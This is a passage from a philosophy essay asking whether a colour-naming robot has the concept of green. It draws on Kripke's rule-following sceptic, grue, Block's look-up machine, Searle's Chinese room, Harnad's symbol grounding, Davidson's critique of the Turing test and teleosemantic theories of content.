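Kripke answered that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so large that you would die before you finished hearing them, so you have no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Simon Blackburn's reply that an ordinary glass is disposed to break in endlessly many places, including Alpha Centauri, though nobody could get it there intact. Perhaps we are disposed to add enormous numbers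 in the same sense. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would not have to be any different to break on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain, the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, which we don't normally count among people's dispositions.

An appeal to what the robot would say works better for colour than for arithmetic. To judge a chip on a planet of Alpha Centauri, the robot would need transport and a lamp, but not the extra memory it would need to add large enough numbers. Some things may be too faint or too large for it ever to judge, but there is plausibly a fact about what it would say of any chip it could hold up to its camera.

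Mistakes are a harder problem. Under a green lamp, the robot may be disposed to call a white card "green". If it meant by "green" whatever it is disposed to call green, the word would apply to white cards under green lamps, and the robot would be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the arithmetical example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake, rather than that she means some other function for which 28 is correct.

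Jared Warren has proposed that only dispositions in normal situations should count, when the person is sober and rested and the air is free of mind-altering chemicals. For the robot, we might specify daylight, a clean lens and a charged battery. The objection is that we need to choose these conditions without already assuming that the robot means green. If it meant "looks green under shop lighting", shop lighting would be the right condition for testing it.

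The robot's corrections help here, because they show which of its answers it treats as mistakes. When its verdict in the shop conflicts with its verdict outdoors, it withdraws the one it gave in the shop. This tendency to correct itself is also a disposition. A sceptic can ask why the corrections should be any more trustworthy than the first answers, and Kripke also objected that a disposition determines only what a speaker will say, while a meaning determines what the speaker should say. Reiland's *Rule‐Following II* surveys recent attempts to solve Kripke's paradox, which has been open for more than forty years. Still, the corrections rule out most of the hypotheses that anyone would seriously consider about a robot.

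Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, gave a different reply to grue, connecting Goodman's puzzle with people's innate flair for natural kinds. Green things strike us as alike in a way that grue things don't. He called this sense of similarity one of our animal endowments (passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Natural selection has presumably favoured a sense of similarity that fits the regularities of nature, because creatures that have one make better predictions. He added that our sense of similarity changes as we grow up, and that scientists eventually replace it in their own work with standards that depend less on how things strike us.

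This explains well how a child learns "green" from a few crayons. Neither he nor his teacher considers grue. But although it explains why people go on in the same way, it doesn't show that this way is correct, so it would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic. The explanation is also awkward to extend to the robot, which didn't evolve. If the robot sorts things by likeness, its standard came from its builders or its training.

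David Lewis looked for the answer outside the speaker, in the world. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that their instances really are alike. Electric charge is perfectly natural, adding is less so, and quadding is less natural still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1983 verdict that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, because somebody who quads does one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. On his view, when a speaker's use of a word fits several properties, the word refers to the most natural of them. Green is more natural than grue, so "green" means green for anybody who uses the word as we do, including a robot.

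Critics have replied that Lewis's view makes it mysterious how we know what we mean. You know immediately, without a theory about which functions are natural, that 125 is the answer that fits what you meant by "plus". The speaker also seems to contribute very little on his view, since the structure of reality largely determines what the words mean. With colour, surfaces that look exactly the same green can reflect quite different mixtures of wavelengths, so green isn't especially natural from a physicist's point of view. Naturalness is a good reason for rejecting grue, but it isn't necessarily a reason to prefer the human concept of green to some tidier physical property that nearly coincides with it. To find out which of these the robot uses, we need to test it on surfaces to which only one applies.

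### Two people, or a person and a robot

These puzzles apply to people as much as to robots. The child with the crayons has named only twenty of them, so his teacher can't rule out by logic alone that he means grue by "green". Kripke's sceptic starts by doubting what you yourself meant last year. Anyone who denies that the robot has our concept of green because its answers also fit grue must, to be consistent, deny that the child and everyone else have it.

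In practice we ignore the bizarre hypotheses. According to Kripke, we ordinarily decide that somebody means addition by "plus" by checking that his answers agree with other people's often enough, and that his wrong answers aren't bizarre, like 5 for 68 + 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this check is useful with the example of someone who wants five apples and needs a grocer who counts as other people do. A robot can meet this standard as well as a grocer can.

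Endlessly many rival concepts fit any finite record of behaviour, whether a human or a robot produced it. The robot's different build still matters, because it weakens the evidence that the robot shares human concepts. When the teacher credits the child with the concept of green, she relies on his having eyes and a brain much like hers and on his finding the same things alike. She has good grounds for this because he is human. Nobody has the same grounds in the robot's case, so twenty crayons are much weaker evidence about the robot's concepts than about the child's.

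The hypotheses worth worrying about are usually less strange than grue. The robot whose camera picks up infrared may use "red" to mean "red or hot". Another might have learned to use "green" partly for leafy texture, and so call a green car "grey". A sensible tester would think about how the robot works, guess where it might judge similarity differently from us, and try those cases first. The tester also has some advantages over the teacher. She can set the robot's clock forward to 2030 and hand it a new chip. She can make a hundred copies and give each a different series of questions, so that no copy's answer depends on what another has heard. After tests like these, we could have less practical doubt about a robot's use of "green" than about most people's.

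### From the Turing test to a capacity for sensible answers

Even if we knew what the robot would say and do in every possible situation, and it never called a blue chip "green", in 2030 or at any other time, that might not settle whether it has the concept of green. Block argued in 1981 that behaviour this good could still come from something with no intelligence at all. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, as stupid people do as well as clever ones. Something without thoughts can't think that a leaf is green, so if he was right, no pattern of behaviour is enough for having the concept.

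Before attacking the Turing test, he improved it by defining intelligence as a disposition to pass the test, rather than as actually passing it. A machine with the disposition may still fail for some irrelevant reason, and one without it may pass by luck. Defining intelligence as passing would rule out such errors by definition, and no measuring instrument is reliable enough to justify that.

This definition still depends on the judges. They might be too sharp, and reject an intelligent machine because its thinking is recognisably mechanical, or they might be too gullible. Whether a machine thinks surely can't depend on how easily people are fooled. Block's example of gullibility was Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines from the 1960s that looked for key words and chose a stock reply. If somebody typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it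 would ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

So Block removed the judges. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without assuming anything about minds, and admitted that this conceded an enormous amount to his opponents. Intelligence, or at least the kind that shows in conversation, would then be the disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Because it says "any series", this definition covers every question an interrogator could have asked, including those nobody thought of.

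Philosophers have three standard objections to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or would behave. First, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what people do depends on several mental states at once. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one you offer only if he realises what it is and doesn't mind owing you a favour. Someone who believes that a light is green may say "red" if he wants you to stop. Second, Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and we can also imagine perfect actors who show pain but never feel it. Third, a paralysed person may be in pain but unable to act on it.

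Block noticed that these objections weaken the definition of intelligence much less than they weaken a behaviourist account of pain. They show that something can be intelligent without being disposed to reply sensibly, because it may be paralysed or may believe that it is safer to look stupid. But they don't show that something could be disposed to reply sensibly to everything without being intelligent. A person can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent would seem to take intelligence.

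One more change, replacing "disposition" with "capacity", deals with the silent and the paralysed. Intelligence becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. A paralysed person has this capacity but lacks the means to use it, and someone who plays the fool has it but chooses not to use it. The definition now avoids all three objections, so anyone who wants to refute it needs a new kind of case, a machine that can reply sensibly to anything but has no intelligence.

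### The machine that looks everything up

The number of different strings of sentences that people can type in an hour is enormous but finite. To build Block's machine, a large team of programmers goes through them and picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. They record all these conversations on tape.

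When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences in that order, picks one and types its fourth. It continues this way for an hour. In a tidier version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the interrogator could say next, and so on through a tree of possible conversations.

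If programmed correctly, the machine can reply sensibly to anything a person could type in the hour, so it is intelligent by the improved definition. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only finds a match and copies out the next line. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

Even a short conversation would require an enormous table. Suppose the interrogator has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, and the conversation lasts 20 turns, or perhaps ten minutes. There are then 1,000^20, or 10^60, possible series of remarks. The programmers must write a reply for the end of each one, as well as for all the shorter series that lead up to them. The Sun contains roughly 10^57 atoms, so even with one reply on each atom, the table would fill about a thousand Suns.

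The machine described so far only types, but our robot also has to look at things and pick them up. Block argued that this makes no difference in principle. An intelligent creature could have eyes like film cameras that pass on a series of pictures made of dots. At any given resolution there are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many series of them in an hour. The programmers could list these series too, and enter next to each one what the robot should do. Block imagined Martians with such eyes who saw only in black and white, but adding colour only makes the list longer. Even a picture of ten dots by ten, in which each dot can have one of eight colours, has about 10^90 versions.

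With a table of this kind, the robot could do everything that the previous section required of somebody who uses "green" as people do. If a customer holds a tie under a shop lamp and asks about its colour, one entry makes the robot say that the tie looks green. If the customer then carries it outside, another entry makes the robot say that it is blue after all. Asked whether a ball that is green all over could also be red all over, the robot says no. But these entries are independent of each other. If somebody changed the "no" to a "yes", the robot would contradict itself on that one occasion, and nothing else it said or did would change. Nothing in the robot corresponds to a person's belief that green excludes red, which affects thousands of that person's answers and actions. I think that is the best reason to deny that the robot has the concept of green.

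Using a table to name colours is not in itself a reason to deny that a robot has colour concepts. An ordinary digital camera records each pixel as one of about 16.7 million combinations of red, green and blue light, and a table giving a colour word for each would fit easily on a phone. If a robot used such a table to name a shade and then reasoned about the answer in the normal way, we would have no more reason to deny that it had the concept of green than to deny it to a person whose eyes respond to light automatically.

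### Objections to the machine

Block argued that his machine refutes the definition even if nobody could build it, because the definition was a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes a claim of that kind. He raised the objection that no such machine could exist himself. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But he added that the obstacle is physical, not psychological. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head, and human minds would be no different.

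Block also suggested ways of making the machine smaller. The test might use Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine needn't do better than people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a modest number of stored conversations, with some of Weizenbaum's tricks to fill the gaps, might do as well as most of us. This seems optimistic, because a tester who can choose any objects and any questions will soon ask something the tricks can't handle. Block himself said that such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of possible conversations.

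An impossible machine is a perfectly good example if we want to know what sensible behaviour consists in. But if we meet a robot and want to know whether it has the concept of green, we can ignore machines that couldn't exist. The robot can't contain a table of every possible conversation, because there is no room for one. So its behaviour can be strong evidence that it understands "green", even though the same behaviour wouldn't amount to understanding.

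In 1978, Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by some method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, since the definition now includes a condition on the inner workings. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If it requires a method that never explodes, people may fail it, because their own methods may explode on long enough tasks. If it only requires that the explosion come late enough, some version of the look-up machine may satisfy it. The second objection is weaker, since it depends on the optimistic idea that somebody could shrink the table. But Dennett's proposal does give up the claim that behaviour alone is enough for intelligence.

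Another objection is that the table contains a great deal of intelligence, because intelligent people wrote it. Talking to the machine would then be like reading letters from its programmers, and we would be right to see understanding behind the answers. Block agreed that the intelligence is the programmers'. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. He compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and holds his own by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the chess is excellent but the moves are all theirs.

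This argument does not deny intelligence to every machine that people design. If engineers give a robot the ability to learn and solve problems, the solutions it finds are its own, just as ours are our own although our parents had a good deal to do with our abilities. The look-up robot finds no solutions, and its "green" has derived meaning, like a road sign's, which it gets from the people who wrote the entries. Block also imagined that the same tapes came into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. The machine would reply exactly as before, but there would be no intelligence anywhere behind the replies. The programmers' role explains why we are tempted to find the machine intelligent, but removing them would not make it any more intelligent, because it would still do only the most elementary processing.

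The remaining objection is that we shouldn't trust our reactions to such a peculiar machine. We can't picture 10^60 entries, so we probably picture a large filing cabinet, which we feel sure doesn't think. Block conceded that intuitions in this area are easy to manipulate. In an earlier paper he had described a robot controlled by an army of little people, each doing one simple job, and had found it absurd that the whole system could have a mind. William Lycan and David Rosenthal replied that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood among the molecules in somebody's brain, it would seem just as absurd that you were inside a person having an experience.

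The warning is fair, and it weakens some of Block's other examples. He thought, for instance, that a computer that predicted your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body would not be thinking, even if it controlled a robot that did everything you would do. He admitted that he hadn't really argued for this, and it is far from obvious. Such a detailed calculation would contain something corresponding to every event in your brain, including whatever happens there when you realise that green excludes red. The case against the look-up machine depends less on a gut reaction, because we know exactly what the machine does at every step and can say what is missing.

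### Canned answers and rules

The look-up robot is an extreme case of what Robinson called canned behaviour. Paula Droege had written in the National Humanities Center discussion that a robot that was only a programmed system, modified by what happened to it, would act no more meaningfully than her robotic vacuum cleaner. In reply, Robinson agreed about canned robots but not about robots with ordinary programs, which work out their responses by rule.

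Suppose ten objects on a table are each one of eleven colours, and somebody asks how many are green. The objects can be coloured in about 26 billion ways, and a canned robot needs a separate entry for each. A programmed robot needs only a rule for recognising green and a rule for counting. The same rule for recognising green also helps it fetch the green cup and notice that none of the apples is ripe. If an engineer damages that rule, the robot gets worse at all of these tasks. The programmed robot, unlike the canned one, therefore has something inside it that functions as a concept.

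This makes it puzzling that in the same National Humanities Center discussion Robinson told Fred Adams that he was "happy with behaviorism for intelligence". A behaviourist ought to say that a canned robot is intelligent if its behaviour is good enough. Robinson must have known about this problem, since his *Computers, Minds, and Robots* (1992) includes a section on "The Block Machine". Perhaps he would deny that the canned robot is intelligent because he requires an intelligent robot to act appropriately in unexpected circumstances, and no circumstances are unexpected for a robot with a complete table. But whether a situation is unexpected depends on what the makers foresaw, which an observer can't tell from the robot's behaviour.

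Robinson's later work suggests a better answer. In *Précis of William S. Robinson's Epiphenomenal Mind*, he describes what people say and do as symptoms of how their whole brain is organised, and holds that words would mean nothing if they didn't come from an organised brain. He still thinks that a robot could have intelligence and understanding. But if behaviour is a symptom, something else could in principle produce the same symptom, as a hot bath can raise a thermometer reading. A canned robot would be an example. This view fits his low opinion of canned robots much better than behaviourism does, but it means giving up the idea that the right behaviour is all there is to intelligence.

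### How little the look-up machine proves

If Block is right, anyone who claims that whoever uses a word intentionally and as people do has the concept must defend that claim. They can say that the look-up robot doesn't use "green" intentionally, because it has no thoughts for the word to express. That reply is reasonable, but it means that nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a robot uses its words intentionally. On Dummett's view, any robot that behaves in the ways essential to a speaker of English has a grasp of the language, so the look-up robot would have one too.

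However, the argument does not show that a robot must work as we do in order to think. One can deny that a look-up table thinks without holding that only a human brain does. Block insisted on this himself, so he readily called his Martians intelligent although their psychology was quite unlike ours.

The argument also doesn't supply a test for other machines. Block could describe what the look-up machine lacked only as a kind of "richness" in the processing, perhaps to do with applying general principles to new problems, and he wished he could say more. In his defence, he argued that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one. He was right, but that doesn't help with less obvious cases. A robot might store a million ready-made answers about colours and work out the rest by rule, and we couldn't use Block's argument to decide whether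 it had the concept of green.

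## The Chinese room, the robot reply and where the robot's meanings come from

Block's argument concerns a machine that copies out stored replies, so it leaves open whether a robot that works out its answers by rule understands them. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the American philosopher Searle (1980) argued that such a robot would understand nothing either, however good its rules were. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't say so. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI claimed that a computer running such a program literally understood the story.

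### Inside the room

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read or even tell apart from Japanese. He follows rules in English for which characters to hand out when certain others come in, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions" and whatever he hands back "answers", but he doesn't know this. With good enough rules and enough practice, he answers as well as a native speaker. If someone passes in the Chinese for "What colour is grass?", he hands out the character for green without knowing that he has said anything about grass or a colour.

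A computer running the program only follows rules, as the man in the room does. If he can follow them all without understanding Chinese, then following them isn't enough for understanding. Searle allowed that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German worse and Chinese not at all, but his argument needed only the clear cases. It covers more machines than Block's argument because the rules can be of any kind. They might include one for counting green objects, or one for concluding that a ball that is green all over isn't red, and the man would apply these too without understanding the symbols.

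According to the systems reply, which Searle heard from people at Berkeley, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. The whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the man, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concluded that nothing in him would.

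This doesn't follow, because a part of a person can have a property that the person lacks. A kidney can weigh 150 grams though its owner doesn't. But Searle also asked what reason anyone has, other than its right answers, to credit the memorised system with understanding. Whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

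### A camera and two arms

Another group of critics, at Yale, suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera for seeing and limbs for acting. Anderson (2005), in *John Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, points out that this robot reply assumes a causal theory of meaning, on which "pig" refers to pigs because real pigs cause speakers to use the word. A desktop computer may write poems about pigs, but it can't recognise a pig placed in front of it. A robot that walks round a farm and correctly names the pigs, horses and chickens has connected the words with the animals.

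Searle replied by moving his room into the robot. Some of the symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. Anderson gives the example of a digital camera's picture of a pig, in which a row of pixels reaches the man in the room as a string of 0s and 1s, just as a typed question would. In the colour-naming robot, he might receive the numbers 120, 190 and 60, look them up, and send out a string that makes the speaker say "green", all without seeing the lime. Searle concluded that neither he nor the robot understands anything, and that the robot moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

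Robinson thought that Searle had a sound point about computers but was no longer entitled to this conclusion, and that he "should have stopped while he was ahead". In the National Humanities Center discussion, Robinson argued that the man who has memorised the rules writes good answers in Chinese without consulting anything, which is some reason to think that he understands them, so Searle has to say why he doesn't. Robinson found the reason in Searle's own paper. The man can connect Chinese words with each other very well, but he can't connect them with the world. If somebody writes to him in Chinese that he should raise his left hand if he'd like a hamburger, he won't raise it, even if he wants one. Robinson thought this was a good reason to deny that the man understands, but that it doesn't apply to a robot that raises its arm when asked and says "green" because there is a lime in front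 of it.

This is persuasive as long as the question is about the robot. The man inside still lacks the connections, but the robot has them, and nobody thinks that one part of a person's brain must understand English before the person can. Searle also can't easily repeat his answer to the systems reply, which was to have the man memorise the rule book, because the robot's camera and arms can't be memorised.

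### Whether symbols can mean anything by themselves

But Searle had a second reason, which was that syntax is not enough for semantics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists this as one of his two key claims. Syntax is the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. A computer's operations depend only on the shapes, so in Searle's view they can't make the symbols about anything. The same program could run on a system of water pipes, and the pipes wouldn't understand Chinese. If shuffling symbols never produces meaning, supplying more symbols from a camera won't help.

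The premise is very plausible. The same digits might record the colour of a lime in one machine and the price of a shirt in another, and no rule for shuffling digits determines which they record. But it only follows that a program isn't enough by itself to give them meaning. Searle himself asked whether anything could understand "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program". The robot is more than its program, because the digits inside it come from light that a lime reflects, and they make an arm reach for the lime. Perhaps those facts give the digits a meaning that the rules can't. As the philosopher Davidson observed in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a purely syntactic program can't contain an account of what its own symbols mean, but this doesn't prove that they mean nothing in a device that runs it.

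Searle held that understanding depends on causal powers like those of the brain. He compared it to photosynthesis, since nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar. The comparison counts more against a desktop computer than against a robot, because a robot that fetches the green cup has a real cup in its hand and isn't simulating anything. It is harder to say whether there is also real thought behind the fetching, but Searle regarded it as an empirical question whether something made of different materials, such as a Martian, could have thoughts.

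So his second reason still holds as a claim about programs, but it doesn't show that the robot lacks the concept of green. It does mean that anyone who says the robot has the concept must explain how a camera and two arms give its symbols meaning when its processor only ever receives more symbols.

### Cash machines and degrees of understanding

Connections with the world can't be the whole explanation, because very simple devices have some. If you ask a cash machine for fifty pounds, it counts out fifty pounds. In the National Humanities Center discussion, Kapitan asked what separates C3PO from such a machine. He didn't think it could be C3PO's titanium skin, since a cash machine could have one too. He didn't think it could be sensations either, because if seeing and hearing words were enough to understand them, he wrote, "we would all be terrifically multilingual".

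Robinson emphasises connections between words and the world. A machine can have many of these or few, which suggests that the difference is one of degree. Searle had warned that this kind of view might lead to crediting even very simple machines with beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have them. Searle asked his readers to take this seriously and consider what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have a belief of any kind, such as a nervous or dogmatic one. If thermostats have beliefs, he argued, minds are everywhere, and we have lost the distinction between minds and livers that we wanted to explain.

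But understanding can come in degrees even if a thermostat has none. Davidson argued that nothing can have only one belief or only one desire. You may learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8.30, but the computer doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. You could add these facts to its memory, but each would require others. Similarly, a chess computer doesn't want to win, because it would need to understand what winning is in general and have other desires that could compete with that one. Davidson thought that until a system has a great deal of what people know, we can say that it contains information but not that it believes anything.

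On this view, C3PO and the cash machine differ in degree, but the cash machine doesn't understand even slightly, just as a single grain of sand isn't a small heap. Its "fifty" is connected only to banknotes and bank balances. It couldn't count fifty eggs, or see why fifty guests won't fit in a lift. A road sign that reports congestion has even fewer connections. The colour-naming robot can use "green" of limes, doors and neckties, and can draw conclusions about things it hasn't seen. At least where colours are concerned, it is much closer to the child with the crayons than to the cash machine. Neither Robinson nor Davidson said precisely how much else it must know before it has any beliefs at all.

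### Second-hand meaning

Droege raised a different worry in the National Humanities Center discussion. However many connections there are, the robot's "green" may still have only derived meaning if programmers supplied them all. She didn't think a robot had to be biological to have more than derived meaning, as long as it could learn from its own mistakes. Suppose C3PO sets out for the sick bay with the morphine, takes a wrong turn and arrives at the helm. Droege argued that if it can recognise this as a mistake and respond to it, it is coming to understand the world for itself.

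The same could happen with colours. A robot goes to fetch a green cup, comes back with a blue one, finds that it hasn't done what it set out to do, and returns to the shelf. The difference between green and blue now matters for what the robot is trying to do, and not only to its makers.

Even if a good enough program can enable a robot to do this, as Robinson replied, the programmers may also have supplied its goals. If the robot wants green cups only because somebody wrote that goal into it, its mistakes may seem to be failures by somebody else's standard. Robinson replied that people are in much the same position. We are born wanting to be fed and to avoid the cold, and we acquire other aims because we see how they serve the ones we have. Even to evaluate our goals, we have to hold some of them fixed. He was discussing whether robots could be responsible for their actions, but the reply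 applies equally to meaning. If our mistakes could be our own only when our goals had no prior source, no person's mistakes would be their own.

If all the people left, a road sign would go on flashing, but its warning would no longer mean anything to anyone. Now suppose that a robot is alone in a warehouse where working charging points have a green light and broken ones have a red light. If it confuses the two, its battery will go flat, whether or not anybody is there to read its signals. We therefore have much better grounds for saying that the robot's inner signal for green has a meaning of its own than for saying the same of the road sign.

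### Grounding symbols in the senses

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's puzzle into a research problem. He called it the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how the symbols inside a system could have a meaning that doesn't depend on the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. It looks up the character for green and finds the characters for colour and grass. When it looks those up, it finds more characters, and it can continue for ever without reaching any grass. Coelho Mollo and Millière also note that Searle asked whether the machine understands, while Harnad asked how its symbols could mean anything and was hopeful that the problem had a solution.

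Harnad's solution was to connect a small stock of words with the senses. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he started from our ability to tell whether two things we perceive are the same and how much they differ, which he traced to two kinds of non-symbolic representation. Iconic representations are copies of the patterns that objects produce on the sense organs, so a robot could compare two of them to judge how alike two limes look. Categorical representations keep only the features that help to identify a kind of thing. If the robot attaches the word "green" to a categorical representation of green things, the word becomes a grounded elementary symbol. The robot can then combine elementary symbols to form new ones. Once it has grounded "green", "bird" and "beak", for example, somebody could tell it what a parrot is without showing it one.

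Harnad therefore thinks typed conversation is the wrong test for a machine. In *Minds, Brains and Turing* (2011), he calls the typed version of the Turing test T2 and prefers a robotic version, T3. To pass T3, a robot must be able to talk about the things words refer to and do what people can do with them, such as recognise and handle them. The colour-naming robot would pass the part of T3 that concerns colours.

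In an online discussion of the essay, Robinson argued that a robot that did all this would understand its words. He imagined one that has done his shopping for years, knows the bus timetables and tells him, truthfully, that it has connected his new speakers to the receiver. He thought such a robot would plainly know what "speaker" meant. Harnad agreed that a robot was unlikely to pass T3 without understanding, but denied that passing was understanding by definition. He held that understanding requires feeling as well as ability, and that Searle can be sure he doesn't understand Chinese because he lacks the feeling of understanding it. Harnad thought a robot was just as unlikely to pass T3 without feeling anything, but added that only the robot could ever know whether it felt anything.

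Feelings of this kind are doubtful evidence, though. Robinson remarked that people can deny that they are blind, and that somebody might understand while wrongly believing that he didn't. He again argued that what the man in the room fails to do when somebody offers him a hamburger in Chinese shows that he doesn't understand. Another participant, Stuart Mirsky, objected that a paralysed person might understand the offer but be unable to act on it. Harnad answered that we should first find a mechanism that can pass the full T3, and only then see what happens when we remove some of its abilities.

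A more serious objection to grounding words in the senses, made by Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that it only connects one kind of representation with another inside the same system. If the word "green" gets its meaning from a stored image, we still need to know what makes the image an image of green things. Resemblance alone seems too weak, since an image of a lime may resemble a tennis ball almost as closely. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) likewise finds that none of the many proposed solutions explains how a system's states come to be about something. Searle made the same point about the camera, but these later critics think that machines might overcome the difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that a system's states are about things in the world when they have the right causal and historical relations to them. They conclude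 that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, but they do not claim that a system with grounded states thereby understands anything.

### What a typed conversation hides

Davidson criticised Turing's test on similar grounds in a 1990 essay. He simplified the game so that an interrogator questions one machine and decides whether it is thinking. Davidson agreed that grammatical, sensible typed answers must be the product of thought, but the thought might be the programmer's. The programmer may have known what the words meant and given the machine only the connections between words. The interrogator can't rule this out, because she sees only words. To find out what a speaker means, we need to know what in the world the speaker is responding to.

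The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later made up a story that illustrates this. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph, and a superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when asked for help with something it had never seen, such as a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt this, since language models often answer such questions plausibly. But if the castaways never notice the change, that strengthens Davidson's case that they can't tell from the messages whether the sender has ever had any contact with coconuts.

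Davidson accepted Turing's reliance on outward evidence but thought that Turing hadn't allowed enough of it. He proposed letting the interrogator see the machine and watch it deal with things that she could see too. Turing had wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, and saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. Davidson replied that the two kinds of ability can't be separated, because a machine's body affects what it can respond to and how well we can interpret it. But he didn't care what the body was made of. He wrote that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still think his friend a person, and would change his mind about what people could be made of.

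The colour-naming robot does well on this version of the test, since it can turn its camera to the door while the interrogator looks at the door too. But Davidson thought that a machine's past also matters. He described a speaker who has never met a dog and has learned the word "dog" from cogs, animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this speaker sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. Davidson, who credited the argument to Putnam, then considered a computer with sensors and a program that make it produce the same sentence whenever a dog is near. He saw no reason to think that the computer means anything by the sentence if it has never encountered dogs before. We can usually assume that people learned their words from the things the words apply to. With a machine, Davidson thought, we have to find out how it came to respond as it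 does, or watch it long enough to see it acquire a history.

### A white wall under red light

One reason to think the past matters is that it helps explain mistakes, which were a problem for the attempt to work out what the robot means from its dispositions. For example, in a photographer's darkroom lit only by a red lamp, the robot might wrongly call a white wall "red".

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started with correlations. The number of rings in a tree carries information about the tree's age because the two vary together. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes correlation, in roughly the information theorist's sense, as the most popular basis for explaining how a physical system's states represent the world. Suppose a state inside the robot, R, switches on when its camera faces something red, but also when it faces a white wall under red light. Correlation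 alone then has the same problem as dispositions, because R would mean "red, or white under red light".

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau turned instead to biological function in the 1980s. The function of a heart is to pump blood, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, because past hearts' pumping led to there being more hearts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, theories of this kind derive the standard of correctness for thoughts from functions. A false belief involves a failure comparable to the diseased heart's. The standard comes from facts about what things are for, so nobody has to set it.

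Millikan focuses on how the rest of the system uses a state. When R is on, the robot's arm puts the object into the red crate. In the past this has succeeded because the object was red, so R can do its job properly only if something red is in front of the camera. In the darkroom, R is on but nothing red is there, so R can't do its job properly. Dretske came to combine correlation with function, and gave learning a larger role. He holds that a state acquires the job of indicating something when learning puts it in control of a movement because it indicates that thing. During training, R switched on for tomatoes and red peppers, and because moving them to the red crate succeeded, R came to control that movement. R therefore has the job of indicating red things, even when it fails to do so.

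These accounts also provide a reply to Searle and Droege. If R acquired its function through the robot's own successes and failures, that function doesn't depend on anyone reading R as a sign. A second robot, into which a technician has copied the finished settings, is a harder case. It has learned nothing itself, so on Dretske's account its R may not yet have a function. On Millikan's account it more plausibly does, because functions can pass from an original to its copies, much as they pass from one generation of hearts to the next.

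According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to explaining content by function is that functions may not be definite enough. If every red thing in the training was a tomato, we can explain R's success equally well by saying that it indicated tomatoes. If the light never changed, R's function may be only to indicate reddish light at the lens. R would then have fulfilled its function in the darkroom, so it would not have been in error there.

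A trainer can greatly reduce this ambiguity by including red cars and green tomatoes, and by sometimes switching on a red lamp and counting "red" as the wrong answer for a white card. After that, only the colour of surfaces explains why training kept R. She can't use training to separate red things from momentary stages of red things, but as Quine showed with his rabbit example, nobody can do that with people either.

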